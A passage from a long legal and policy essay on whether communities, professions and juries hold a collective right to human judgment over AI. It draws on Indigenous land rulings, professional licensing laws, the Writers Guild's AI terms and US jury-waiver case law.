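The Ogiek, a forest people who traditionally live by hunting and gathering, won a similar judgment in 2017 from the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, whose rulings bind Kenya. In 2009 the government had given them 30 days to leave the Mau Forest, saying it needed to protect the trees. The Court found no evidence that the Ogiek were the main cause of the forest's decline. In 2022 it ordered Kenya to pay them 157.85 million shillings (about $1.3 million), give them collective title to their land, and consult them according to their own traditions.

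Kenya has done little of this. It registered the Endorois's representative body, as the Commission had recommended, but the task force it appointed in 2014 to consider the decision had no Endorois members, and more than a decade after losing the case it had not returned the land. In November 2023, Kenyan rangers and police evicted hundreds more Ogiek from the forest. The Charter let both communities be heard as peoples, as the Lubicon never were, but neither has recovered its land so far.

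### What the right protects

All three disputes were about land, but the African rulings also apply to other decisions. The African Commission held that the right to development covers both process and outcome, and that a state violates it by failing on either. In the Ogiek judgment, the Court criticised Kenya for not involving the Ogiek in deciding on the health, housing and other programmes that affected them. A government that used an AI system to give a community excellent houses could therefore still violate the right if it did not involve the community. On this point the law protects more than the "right to a better decision" that Huq prefers.

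It is less clear what the community must have besides good outcomes. Suppose 100 families in an Indigenous community of 2,000 people want permits to fish a lake that can support only 60 permits a year. Every spring a council of elders hears the families and shares out the permits. The elders remember which family gave up a place last year so that a widow could fish, and they favour that family.

The community's right might protect a say in decisions, in which case a ministry could run the lake as long as it listened to the community first. It might protect a way of deciding, such as the spring hearing and the custom of repaying generosity. Or it might guarantee that the community's own people decide, by whatever method they like.

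The Declaration supports all three readings. Article 19 protects a say by requiring states to consult Indigenous peoples to obtain their consent to laws and measures that may affect them. Article 34 protects customs and procedures, and Article 33 lets a people determine the structure of its institutions and select their members. The Human Rights Committee gave weight to the third reading in *Sanila-Aikio v. Finland* (2018). A Finnish court had added people to the electoral roll of the Sámi Parliament whom the Parliament's own bodies had rejected. The Committee found a breach of the right to take part in public affairs, which it interpreted in light of common Article 1. The complaint concerned who could choose the Parliament's members, since the Sámi still had a parliament and the same procedures for voting in it.

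### When a ministry installs the system

Suppose the ministry takes the permits away from the elders and has an AI system rank the families by their past catch. The family that stepped aside for the widow caught nothing last year, so it drops down the list. This violates the right on any of the three readings, at least if the ministry never asked. But the ministry would have committed the same violation by sending a biologist to rank the families. The wrong is that an outsider made the decision, and under the Declaration it is no worse if the outsider used a machine.

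AI can still make such takeovers easier and harder to notice, because it works from records that outsiders made. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a draft study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples for the Human Rights Council, reports that India dispossessed Adivasi communities when it digitised its land records without accounting for their collective ownership. In July 2026, the federation of the Khmer Krom, who live in Vietnam's Mekong Delta, told an Expert Mechanism panel on AI that Vietnam denies their Indigenous status, and that systems trained on official records may present this denial as objective fact. This account of the panel relies on an automatic UN transcript, which garbles some names.

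A more sophisticated ministry could train a model on forty years of the elders' decisions, use it in place of their meeting, and claim that it still respects the community's way of deciding and has removed only the travel costs. This would violate Article 18 even if the model learned the custom about widows and matched the elders 95% of the time, because the article protects the institution as well as its results. The elders might also decide next spring that families who have moved to the city should no longer get permits, but the model would keep applying the old custom until someone in the ministry retrained it. A people has the right to develop its customs, and it can't do so if the state keeps applying an old version of them.

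The ministry might also use a model to predict whether the community would agree to a dam. One delegation on the panel asked what safeguards could prevent "AI-generated free, prior, and informed consent". Such consent is an agreement that a people must be free to give or refuse, with full information, before a project starts. Article 19 requires states to seek it through the people's own representative institutions. Even an accurate prediction can't replace this consent, because nobody in the community has agreed to anything. Existing law comes closest to requiring human judgment here, because people with authority to speak for the community have to consider the dam and answer.

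Members also cannot give this consent one by one. In *EMRIP19* (2026), its statement to the same panel, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus complains that governments, academics and companies are turning Indigenous languages and knowledge into datasets for AI. It insists that clicking a consent box is not enough, and that decisions about shared knowledge must follow customary law and collective decision-making. If 1,999 of the lake's people each accepted an app's terms, the community would still not have agreed to let the app's maker use its stories. The co-op's members lacked this protection when they gave up their votes one at a time.

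The Declaration gives Indigenous people less protection when the state makes its own decisions about them. On the panel, a commissioner from the Philippines reported that Australia's human rights commission was concerned about AI tools that rate detainees by their risk of escape or violence. A prison isn't one of the community's institutions, so Articles 4 and 34 offer little help. The state would have to consult Indigenous peoples before adopting such a tool, but a detainee who wanted a person to assess her would need an individual right to that.

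### When the council adopts it

Now suppose the elders are tired of being accused of favouring their relatives. They call an assembly, which agrees by the usual custom to let an AI system allocate the permits. The ministry tries to forbid this on the grounds that human judgment is important.

The Declaration supports the elders' position. Article 33 lets the community determine the structure of its institutions, and Articles 18 and 34 let it develop them as well as maintain them. These rights do not oblige the community to keep an institution. If the ministry insisted on human elders, it would be substituting its own idea of good decision-making for the community's, as it did when it imposed the ranking system. Any general right to human judgment that outsiders could enforce would therefore conflict with the group right that peoples already have.

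Members who dislike the system are in a more difficult position. They can object if the elders skipped the assembly, because the right belongs to the people, not its council. They can rely on the human rights standards in Article 34 if, for example, the system gives women fewer permits. But after *Lubicon*, they can't take a self-determination claim to the Human Rights Committee, and a court that follows *Santa Clara Pueblo* would send them back to the community's own institutions. If the system also hears appeals, there may be no person there to hear them.

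Indigenous organisations generally don't object to AI itself. At the July panel, the World Amazigh Congress, which represents the Amazigh (Berber) peoples, announced a platform to help Indigenous institutions with land protection, legal files and "AI-assisted decision support". In the advice attached to its 2025 study, the Expert Mechanism asks states to develop algorithms that help Indigenous peoples exercise their rights, including their rights to decision-making and self-governance. The study also describes a 2024 agreement between Indigenous peoples in Russia's Yamal region and the regional government to turn a database on the peoples' housing and economic conditions into an AI-based platform. The peoples agreed to the platform, but the study doesn't report that they control it.

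Most of the panel's demands were about control. The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues (2025) had already recommended that UN bodies working on AI include Indigenous peoples in their decisions. One speaker said that in 2026 the Forum urged governments and others to include a section on Indigenous peoples in every AI framework. A member of the Sámi Parliament in Norway connected self-determination with data sovereignty, which the United Nations (2026) describes as Indigenous peoples' right to govern how data about them is collected, interpreted and used. Another speaker proposed a council that could veto public-sector AI projects. The Philippine commissioner, speaking for a global alliance of national human rights institutions, said the question was how AI is governed, who controls it and whose values it reflects, not whether to use it.

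Two speakers came closer to defending human judgment itself. Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian at McGill University, said that when outsiders build a language model in Hawaiian, they put the community in a "strange backseat position" to a system that only synthesises whatever material it can find. She asked whether anyone has a right to refuse. A technology founder argued that an accountable, accredited person, never an algorithm, should make the final decision in sentencing, diagnosis, hiring and military strikes. But this demand applies to everyone, and it relies on the authority of professionals, not of peoples.

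### Control without judgment

The law and most of these statements therefore protect control by the right people, and protect human judgment only where that control depends on it. A people must be able to give or refuse consent itself and to keep its human institutions if it wants them, but it may also stop using them.

However, control also depends on judgment. As in the town, a supplier could change the model after people had lost the practice of deciding, and they might not notice that families who help widows were losing out again. The community would still legally own the institution, but an outsider would decide how the lake was shared. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, guards against such dependence by building its own language tools and keeping its recordings under a licence that the community governs.

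Like the irrevocable referendum, a transfer that the community couldn't undo would end its self-determination. Article 20 of the African Charter calls self-determination "inalienable", which suggests that no generation may give it away for good. But neither the Endorois nor the Ogiek relied on Article 20, so their cases don't establish how a court would apply that word to a people that wanted to give up the right.

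Article 4 may be more useful to the lake community, because it covers both self-government and ways of financing it. The elders could ask the state to help pay for a human hearing every few years, where they would allocate the permits themselves and compare the results with the system's. The town's residents could ask their government for the same thing, but as a matter of policy, because they are part of a people and not a people of their own.

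## Professions and acts reserved to their members

Many professions already have the kind of law that the town and the lake community would like, one that punishes outsiders for making the group's decisions. In most countries the state can prosecute a person who pulls teeth without a licence, even if they do it well. But legislators wrote most of these laws to keep out unqualified people, and it is often unclear whether the laws also stop a dentist, a lawyer or a therapist from passing the work to AI.

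### How professions win and lose work

The American sociologist Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), describes professions as competing for work. He calls the link between a profession and its tasks its jurisdiction, and he divides the tasks into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Diagnosis interprets the facts of a case using the profession's knowledge, and treatment prescribes what to do. Inference is the reasoning that connects them when the right treatment isn't obvious. A doctor who recognises a common infection can prescribe the usual antibiotic with little inference, but needs much more if the patient is pregnant and that drug has already failed.

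Abbott thinks the amount of inference in a profession's work affects how well the profession can defend that work. A task that needs very little inference becomes routine, and lower-paid workers can learn it. If every case needs a great deal, the profession has trouble showing outsiders that its methods work.

Abbott's main example of a lost jurisdiction is personal problems, such as grief and anxiety. In the nineteenth century Americans took these largely to the clergy. Neurologists, psychiatrists and later psychotherapists redefined them as matters for their own expertise, and Abbott titles the last part of this account "The Clergy Surrender". These professions then faced rivals too, and the blog post *The professions as an object of study* (2008) notes how much attention he gives to the struggle between psychiatrists and social workers.

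When two professions compete for the same work, one may take all of it, supervise the other, divide the work with it or keep only an advisory role. Rules about AI in the professions produce similar arrangements, but software has no professional association to argue for it, although the company that sells it may have lobbyists.

A profession keeps its jurisdiction by persuading legislators, the public and employers, and it can succeed even if it doesn't deserve that jurisdiction. So a law that reserves a task to lawyers doesn't show that they have a moral right to it.

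### Titles, acts and personal performance

The law protects professional work in several ways, which affect AI very differently. Reserved titles limit who may call themselves a member of a profession. In Britain, the Medical Act 1983 makes it an offence to pretend to be a registered doctor, but it doesn't generally forbid unregistered people to treat the sick. Separate laws reserve particular tasks, such as prescribing certain medicines.

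A reserved act is a task that the law forbids anyone but a licensed or appointed person to perform, under any job title. Ontario's Regulated Health Professions Act (1991) lists 14 of these "controlled acts". One is telling a patient which disease is causing her symptoms when she is likely to rely on the answer. Ontario added psychotherapy for serious disorders to the list in 2017. Only members of authorized professions, and people to whom they delegate the acts, may perform them, with exceptions for first aid and healing by prayer.

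Article 2232 of Italy's Civil Code (1942) requires professionals to carry out a client's assignment in person. They may use assistants under their own direction and responsibility, but only if the contract or custom allows it and the nature of the work permits it.

| Protection | A company offers an AI service directly to the public | A professional passes her work to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved title | Allowed, if the service doesn't use the title | Allowed |
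| Reserved act | Forbidden | Depends on the rules about delegation |
| Personal performance | Not affected | Forbidden beyond some point |

Reserving an act to a profession's members is not enough on its own to keep the work with humans, because a member may still be free to delegate all of it to AI. A duty to perform the work personally is not enough on its own either, because it does not bind an AI company that has no professionals in it.

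The Legal Services Act 2007 regulates lawyers in England and Wales mainly by reserving six acts: appearing in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain documents such as property transfers, preparing the papers for probate (the court's approval to deal with a dead person's estate), notarial work and administering oaths. Doing any of these without authorisation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Ordinary legal advice and will-writing are not reserved, so a company can sell both through a chatbot.

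The six legal activities reserved under the Legal Services Act 2007 were all already regulated under earlier laws, according to the Act's official notes, though the Lord Chancellor, a government minister, may add to them. No one chose them by asking which tasks most need a lawyer's judgment. Nelson, in the New Law Journal, quotes the legal scholar Stephen Mayson's description of them as "historical anachronisms" that often emerged from old political bargains.

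### New rules for therapists, insurers and Italian professionals

Some recent laws deal with AI directly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public, and a company can't avoid this rule by using AI. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The legislature's record of the bill, *HB1806* (2025), shows no action since the Act took effect.

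The Act also restricts how licensed therapists use AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, and to draft treatment plans if they review and approve them. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions or mental states. In Abbott's terms, the Act largely bars AI from diagnosis and lets it help with inference and treatment only under supervision.

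A client can't waive these limits. The Act requires her consent before AI assists with a session that the therapist records or transcribes, but it doesn't let her consent to a therapist's AI system talking her through a panic attack. She can probably still seek the same help from a general chatbot, because the Act defines therapeutic communication as taking place in a clinical or professional setting and exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. The rule could therefore move her from an AI system supervised by a therapist to an unsupervised one.

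Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets them use AI in this review but bars the software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another competent health professional must make that decision after considering the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. Because the ban covers only decisions that go against the patient, it seems to let software approve requests at once.

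The licensed reviewer California requires usually works for the insurer, however, and the insurer decides how long she has for each claim. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large American insurer, had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected through one of its review systems. A doctor can't weigh reasons that quickly, so a review done at that speed gives the patient a licensed person's signature without her judgment.

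Italy's Law 132 (2025) takes a broader approach. Article 13 covers the "intellectual professions" in general, which include lawyers, engineers and architects. They may use AI only for instrumental and supporting activities, and the professional's own intellectual work must prevail. She must also tell the client, in clear and simple language, which AI systems she uses, so that the client can go on trusting her. A separate article lets AI support diagnosis and the choice of treatment but leaves the decision to doctors. FNOMCeO, the doctors' federation, announced it to its local presidents in *Comunicazione n. 92* (2025) under the heading "medical act". (The same law reserves decisions in court to judges, who hold a public office.)

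C3I, the information engineering committee of Italy's engineers, takes Article 13 to mean that the professional's intellectual work remains central to the service (*Impatto della Legge 132/2025 (in vigore dal 10/10/2025) sulla professione di ingegnere*, 2025). But it is hard to measure whether that work "prevails". Suppose an engineer would need 20 hours to design a footbridge, and AI drafts the design in a minute, which she then spends two hours checking. Her work prevails by 120 to one in time spent, but she does only a tenth of the work she would have done without AI. Article 13 doesn't specify which measure to use and sets no penalty of its own. Fabiano's *Alcune note su intelligenza artificiale e professioni intellettuali* (2025) also expects the new rules to be difficult to apply because of the particular nature of professional services.

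### Who conducts a case in England

Law firms in England have long let unqualified staff run routine cases. In the Mazur litigation, two people whom a firm was suing over unpaid fees objected that the employee handling the claim was not authorised to conduct litigation. In 2025 the High Court held that such an employee could support a solicitor but could not conduct the case, even under supervision. On that view, many people in law firms and law centres had been committing a crime.

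The Court of Appeal's *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026) reversed this decision. The judges held that "conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, whereas "carry on" refers to directing them, controlling them and taking responsibility for them. An unauthorised employee may therefore perform any of the tasks for a solicitor, who is still the one carrying on the litigation. The solicitor has to supervise properly, and the regulators settle the details. Sometimes she will need to approve each step in advance, but in routine matters it may be enough to hold regular meetings and check a sample of the work.

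According to Coupland (2026), there will be no further appeal in *Mazur*. But a solicitor can't simply lend her name to a case. LexisNexis' *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2026) cites Lady Justice Andrews's caution that it is still an offence if an unauthorised person is really carrying on the litigation himself rather than acting for an authorised person.

The case concerned human staff, and its reasoning works well for them. Suppose a solicitor is responsible for 500 debt claims and checks one in twenty. She never looks at the other 475, but a clerk has thought about each one and can explain what he did. If software replaces the clerk, the solicitor's responsibility stays the same, but nobody has exercised judgment on those 475 claims. The Court's test protects the part of human judgment that consists of a person answering for the decision, and leaves it to the regulators to protect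 the other part, a person weighing the reasons.

The Court also mentioned seven steps that probably fall outside the conduct of litigation altogether, although the parties had largely agreed on these and didn't argue them. They include giving legal advice about the proceedings, writing to the other side, gathering evidence and instructing experts. The steps that clearly remain reserved are formal ones, such as issuing the claim and serving documents. So filing a claim is more clearly reserved than deciding whether it is worth bringing.

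### AI that performs reserved work

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, has authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that works mainly through AI and helps businesses recover unpaid debts in the small claims court. The system takes each step only with the client's approval and can't suggest case law, because language models sometimes invent cases. Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces.

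In 2026 Garfield won its first trial. NDTV reports that a freelance consultant paid £400 and won a £7,000 dispute after the system prepared the case and a human barrister argued it. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, writes that no lawyer oversaw the work before the trial. That is hard to reconcile with the supervision and monitoring the SRA describes, unless the solicitors were checking only some of the files. Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026) reports that another firm, Conclusive Legal, offers fixed-price litigation and describes itself as AI-powered but "human first".

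In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which a system from the company Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the system can renew without a doctor approving each one. This looks like work that Abbott would expect a profession to lose early, since renewing a stable patient's blood pressure tablets seldom takes much inference. It takes more when a patient's condition has changed without the patient noticing, and the pilot's value depends on how well the system identifies these patients.

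Elsewhere regulators have mostly kept responsibility with the human. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, treats the use of AI as outsourcing, so the barrister remains personally responsible for the result, according to Mondaq's *The BSB Have Released AI Guidance*. The same article describes a May 2026 case in which a judge found that Pinsent Masons, a major law firm, had misled the court with AI-generated errors. The firm then used AI to draft its letter of explanation, which was also inaccurate. Mondaq's *Solicitors Regulation Authority Issues A Warning Notice On The Misuse Of AI* records that the SRA received 42 reports of possible misuse of AI in the year to July 2026.

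Cases like these show that a lawyer can be responsible for a document she hasn't read. Legal Futures' *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer's duty* (2026) raises the same problem about lawyers who remain responsible for judgments they may no longer reason through themselves.

### Writers who bargained for it

A group can also secure human judgment by contract, without a licence. Nobody needs one to write a film, but the Writers Guild of America negotiates minimum terms with the main American studios on its members' behalf. After a strike of 148 days in 2023, it won the first detailed terms on AI:

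- AI can't count as a writer, so material it produces can't reduce a human writer's credit or rights.
- A studio can't require a writer to use AI, though she may choose to if the studio agrees.
- A studio must tell a writer if anything it gives her to work on came from AI.

These terms protect a writer's pay, credit and freedom to work in her own way, but they don't stop a studio from generating an outline and hiring her to finish it. The 2023 agreement also set minimum numbers of writers for many television series, rising to six for seasons of 13 episodes or more, though it exempts series written by one person. This may do more to keep people judging together. A room of six people who argue about a character is a participatory good in Réaume's sense, and under these minimums the studio can't replace five of them with software and keep one to approve the result.

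The next agreement runs from May 2026 to May 2030 and keeps the 2023 provisions except where the negotiators amended them, according to WGA (2026). The addition on AI was modest. A studio that licenses writers' work to train a generative AI system must notify the Guild in writing, and the Guild can ask to discuss payment, as Screen Daily reports. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the contract summary fairly light on AI. Members approved the agreement by 4,282 votes to 456, and Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026) emphasised the rescue of their health fund.

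Bargaining settles some questions that statutes leave open. The Guild is an organised group with a vote, the duty falls on named companies, and an individual writer can't sign away the minimum terms. But the Guild can trade the protection for something else in 2030, and members worried about health insurance may want it to. Studios may also prefer writers who volunteer to use AI, just as employers may prefer workers who opt out of Britain's 48-hour week.

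Few groups can use this route. It requires a union strong enough to strike, and competition law may bar independent workers from agreeing on common terms. Most literary translators are freelancers, so they may not even have the right to bargain collectively, although the European Commission has applied competition law less strictly to some self-employed people since 2022.

### Licences and incomes

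Economists have long suspected that licensing mainly protects the people who hold the licences. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that even doctors should not need one. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compares occupations that some American states license and others don't. It estimates that licensing raises wages by about 15% and reduces employment by about 29%, and that the combined average loss to workers and clients is 12% of the value the occupation creates.

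Research on one reserved act, prescribing medicines, is closer to the question of AI. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) studied states that let nurse practitioners prescribe without a doctor's supervision. The price of a routine check-up for a child fell by 3% to 16%, and the researchers found no increase in infant mortality. Doctors had presumably defended their control of prescribing on safety grounds.

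Past estimates of what licensing costs clients are a poor guide to the cost of keeping AI out, which may be several times larger. Suppose a therapist charges £60 a session, and licensing has raised that price by 15%. Without licensing the session would cost about £52, so the restriction costs the client about £8. If an AI system could provide a session that the client found just as good for £5, a rule against it would cost her £55.

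Some of the evidence favours licensing. Kleiner and Soltas also find that clients are willing to pay more for licensed workers, which makes up for about 80% of the higher prices. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) finds that deaths among mothers fell by roughly 7% when American states and cities began to require licences for midwives in the early twentieth century. But those laws replaced untrained midwives with trained ones, whereas an AI system may be better informed than the people it would replace.

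The sociologist Eliot Freidson's reply doesn't depend on individual practitioners being better. In *Professionalism* (2001), he argued that markets organise work around what customers will buy and bureaucracies around what managers want, while professions leave it to the people who do it. Doctors decide among themselves what counts as good medicine. They discuss difficult cases, publish their failures, train their successors and discipline one another. On his view, they can do this only if they have some shelter from competition, since a doctor who must compete with cheaper rivals every day has little time to teach.

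AI would threaten this arrangement even if it gave better advice in each case. A patient whose AI system diagnoses her correctly has lost nothing, but if no one trains as a doctor any more, soon nobody outside the AI companies could notice that the standard of diagnosis had slipped or argue that it should change. Like the last human judge, a few remaining doctors could treat patients who asked for them but could not keep a medical profession going.

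But professions don't always use their protected status in this way. The textbook chapter *Boundary work and social closure* describes how medicine won its autonomy by stressing objectivity and technical knowledge, while the personal side of practice declined. If that is right, then partly to secure their market, doctors gave up some of the judgment that people now want to protect from machines.

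### Whose right it is

In announcing its law prohibiting AI therapy, Illinois said it would protect patients from unqualified AI products "while also protecting the jobs" of the state's qualified providers, as quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). The Act's purpose clause, however, mentions only the people who seek therapy. In a press release from the state's licensing department (IDFPR, 2025), the social workers' association called the law a win for both "public protection and professional integrity".

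On the choice theory, the best candidate for holder of the right in Illinois is, oddly, the department. Neither the client nor the therapists can release a company from its duty not to offer her AI therapy. The department comes closest to controlling that duty, because it investigates violations and collects the fines, but the law does not exist for its sake. On the interest theory, the client is the most plausible holder, because her safety is the best reason for the duty. Therapists benefit too, but their wish for more work would not justify forbidding everyone else to offer a service, so benefiting from the ban does not give them a right to it.

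The public also has an interest in professionals who can still exercise judgment. People who are well today may need a therapist in ten years, and every patient depends on somebody knowing when a standard treatment has stopped working. Each person's share of this interest is small, which fits Raz's conditions for a collective right. But then the right belongs to the public, and the profession looks after it. Professions may not do this reliably, partly because they disagree among themselves. In the Mazur litigation, the Law Society, which represents solicitors, argued that unauthorised staff could not conduct cases under supervision, while CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, argued that they could. Each position suited many of the body's own members.

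Professionals have one claim of their own, which is that anyone who has to answer for a decision should have the time and information to make it, and should be able to reject an AI system's advice without a penalty. Regulators hold a lawyer or a doctor responsible for whatever AI produces under her name. If her employer gives her 400 files a day and questions her whenever she disagrees with the system, she takes the blame for decisions she had no real chance to make. Although this strong interest is mostly individual, it needs a group to defend it, because an employer can replace one doctor who refuses to sign but can't easily replace all of them. A professional body could, for instance, limit how many decisions its members sign each day.

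### When the claim serves more than the members

A profession's claim to keep its decisions from AI deserves support from outsiders only if the work calls for judgment. This test excludes much of the work professions now reserve for their members, including some formal steps in English litigation. It probably also excludes most repeat prescriptions, provided that someone can spot the unusual ones.

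The members also have to make the judgments themselves. A law that requires a human decision could set a minimum time for it, or require auditors to give a sample of files to new reviewers and publish how often they disagree with the original decisions. If reviewers at an insurer uphold the system's recommendation in every case, including cases where the auditors have planted an error, they are approving the recommendations without judging them.

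Outsiders also need some power over which acts are reserved. If only therapists can say whether AI therapy is safe, the public can't tell whether their warnings reflect real danger or a wish to protect their business. A board on which patients and other non-members hold most of the seats could review each reserved act every five years, using the results of pilots such as Utah's. The profession would give evidence, but the board would decide.

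Reserving work to a profession can harm people the profession doesn't serve. A freelancer with a £7,000 unpaid invoice may be unable to afford a solicitor, and a rule that reserved her whole case to solicitors would then protect her from bad legal work but leave her without legal help. The reservation is easier to defend if it covers only the cases that professionals take, or if the profession makes sure that people with other cases get help.

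A legislature might be able to test a profession's motives. Suppose a licence adds £6,000 a year to the income of a therapist who would otherwise earn £40,000. The legislature could offer to keep AI out of therapy on condition that each therapist spends that £6,000 on treating people who can't pay, which at £60 a session would provide 100 free sessions a year. Therapists who care mainly about human judgment would have good reason to accept, since they would still earn as much as in an open market before AI. They might refuse for respectable reasons, such as exhaustion. But if they wanted the ban only without the condition, the legislature could reasonably suspect that it was for their own benefit.

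## The jury as the community's right to judge

Reserved acts are usually decisions kept for people with special training, but the criminal jury keeps a decision for people who need none. In a typical American felony trial, twelve residents whom a court has summoned more or less at random hear the evidence, decide whether the defendant is guilty, and are then discharged. If the law already recognises a community's right to judge for itself, the jury is the most likely place to find it.

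On Raz's account, the defendant's right to a jury is probably individual. If her neighbours also had a right, based on their interest in how the community punishes, she could not give it up on their behalf.

### Two texts about one jury

The US Constitution provides for criminal juries twice. Article III, which sets up the federal courts, requires that "the trial of all crimes, except in cases of impeachment, shall be by jury". It does not describe this as anyone's right. The Sixth Amendment, ratified in 1791, gives "the accused" the right to a speedy and public trial by an impartial jury, along with the rights to a lawyer and to confront opposing witnesses.

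Akhil Amar, a constitutional scholar at Yale, argues in *The Bill of Rights as a Constitution* (1991) that the words "all" and "shall" in Article III make jury trials mandatory in criminal cases. He treats the jury as part of the structure of government. On that view, a defendant and a judge cannot agree to do without the jury, just as the Senate and the president cannot agree to pass a law without the House. He reads the Sixth Amendment as adding protections for the accused without repealing the Article III requirement. Guilty pleas remain possible because Article III governs trials, and a defendant who admits the crime has no trial.

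In *The Lost Meaning of the Jury Trial Right*, the legal scholar Laura Appleman (2009) reaches a similar conclusion from documents from early England, the American colonies and the Revolutionary War. According to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *History of Juries*, she concludes that the right to a jury trial originally belonged to the community, and that the jury represented the community's ability to judge one of its own members. In *The Collective Jury Right and the Sixth Amendment*, Appleman (2015) adds that people have dismissed the right too easily because they misunderstood it.

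The jury can be both a community's right and a defendant's right. A colonist who feared the King's judges could value it as the town's institution and as his own protection. The two views lead to different results only when a defendant wants to be tried without a jury.

### Who may give the jury up

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Patton v. United States* (1930), the defendants had been tried for conspiring to bribe a federal Prohibition agent. After a week one juror fell seriously ill, and both sides agreed to continue with eleven. The eleven convicted, and the defendants appealed, arguing that they had never had the power to agree. In effect, they were using the community's claim to judge to get out of their own agreement.

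The Court held that a constitutional jury meant exactly twelve, so giving up one juror was the same in principle as giving up all of them. The judges therefore had to decide whether the Constitution made the jury "a part of the frame of government" or only guaranteed one to the accused, and they decided it was only a guarantee to the accused. In 1970 the Court changed its mind about the number twelve, which it called a "historical accident" (Gordon 1986, *Patton v. United States*).

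The judges in *Patton* relied mainly on history. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century authority on English law, had called the jury a privilege, and they found nothing in the founding debates to suggest anyone thought it an inseparable part of the courts. But when the Court returned to the subject in 1965, it acknowledged that some framers, including Alexander Hamilton, had apparently believed the Constitution made the jury the only way to determine guilt. Justice Joseph Story had apparently taken the same view in an 1834 trial, although the judges in *Patton* had quoted him in support of their own.

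The other argument was that a defendant may plead guilty and have no trial at all, so it would be odd to stop her from choosing a trial before a judge. On Amar's reading, the two choices differ because a check by ordinary people matters most when a defendant denies the charge and the state seeks to punish her on disputed facts. This answer depends on guilty pleas being honest admissions. If many defendants plead guilty to avoid a trial, the state can punish people on disputed facts without that check.

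*Patton* left the community some protection, because a defendant can waive a jury only if the prosecutor and the judge consent, and the judge should be more cautious the graver the crime. But nobody outside the case can challenge the waiver if they consent too readily. The government had told the Court that judges sitting alone tried over 90% of the cases in Baltimore's criminal court in 1924.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Singer v. United States* (1965) concerned a man who had used the mail to trick amateur songwriters into paying him to market their songs. He asked for a trial by judge alone to save time. The judge was willing but the prosecutor refused, and a jury convicted him on 29 of 30 counts. The Court held that he had no right to insist on a judge. It reasoned that being able to waive a right doesn't entitle a defendant to its opposite, so a defendant who can waive a public trial, for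 example, can't demand a secret one.

So American law can hold a defendant to a jury she doesn't want, as a community right would require. But it leaves the decision to the prosecutor, who need not give reasons. The Court justified this partly by the government's interest, as a party to the case, in a tribunal likely to be fair. It trusted prosecutors to act as servants of the law, but a prosecutor who wants a quick conviction has good reason to agree to waive the jury. By the same logic, a federal defendant could not insist on a verdict from an AI system, however accurate it was.

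### The excluded juror and the people's control

In *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a prosecutor violates a potential juror's right to equal treatment by removing that person because of race. Larry Joe Powers, a white man on trial for murder, had objected when the prosecutor used seven of ten peremptory challenges, which remove a potential juror without a stated reason, against Black people. Ohio argued that a white defendant had no grounds to object, but the Court disagreed. It described jury service as the most significant chance, apart from voting, that most citizens have to take part in democracy.

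Excluded jurors seldom sue, because they have little money at stake and no say in the proceedings, so the U.S. Supreme Court let the defendant raise their claim. The defendant has a strong motive to do so, since a successful objection can overturn his conviction. Justice Clarence Thomas (1998) later objected that he could not see how "letting a white murderer go free" vindicated the rights of excluded Black jurors. Thomas's objection has some force, because a reversal gives the juror nothing except the knowledge that excluding jurors by race is riskier for prosecutors. At oral argument in *Powers*, the Court had asked whether a member of the public could challenge the exclusion, and counsel answered that a witness could probably file a criminal complaint.

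Each resident therefore has a right that the state not exclude her from juries because of her race, but no right to sit on any particular jury. Her right is like a right to take part in a shared activity if it takes place. If every defendant in the county waived a jury, no one would have excluded her.

The U.S. Supreme Court has come closest to Amar's view in *Blakely v. Washington* (2004). Ralph Blakely had pleaded guilty to kidnapping his estranged wife. The facts he admitted allowed a sentence of at most 53 months, but the judge gave him 90 after finding that he had acted with "deliberate cruelty". The Court held, by five votes to four, that a judge could not lengthen a sentence based on such a fact unless a jury had found it or the defendant had admitted it. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, called the jury right "a fundamental reservation of power in our constitutional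 structure". He said that voting gives the people ultimate control over legislators and the executive, and that the jury gives them control over the courts.

Yet Scalia also wrote that a defendant may waive a jury trial, and that the Sixth Amendment does not guarantee that any particular number of jury trials will take place. This fits poorly with the idea that the jury reserves power to the people. Candidates cannot cancel an election and have a judge choose the winner, even if they all agree.

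The practical gain was also mixed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor predicted in dissent that the ruling would shift sentencing power to judges. A year later the U.S. Supreme Court applied the ruling to the federal sentencing guidelines and, as a remedy, made them advisory, so judges could go on finding such facts themselves. Kansas, however, had already responded to an earlier, similar ruling by having juries make the extra findings.

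### How jury trials became rare

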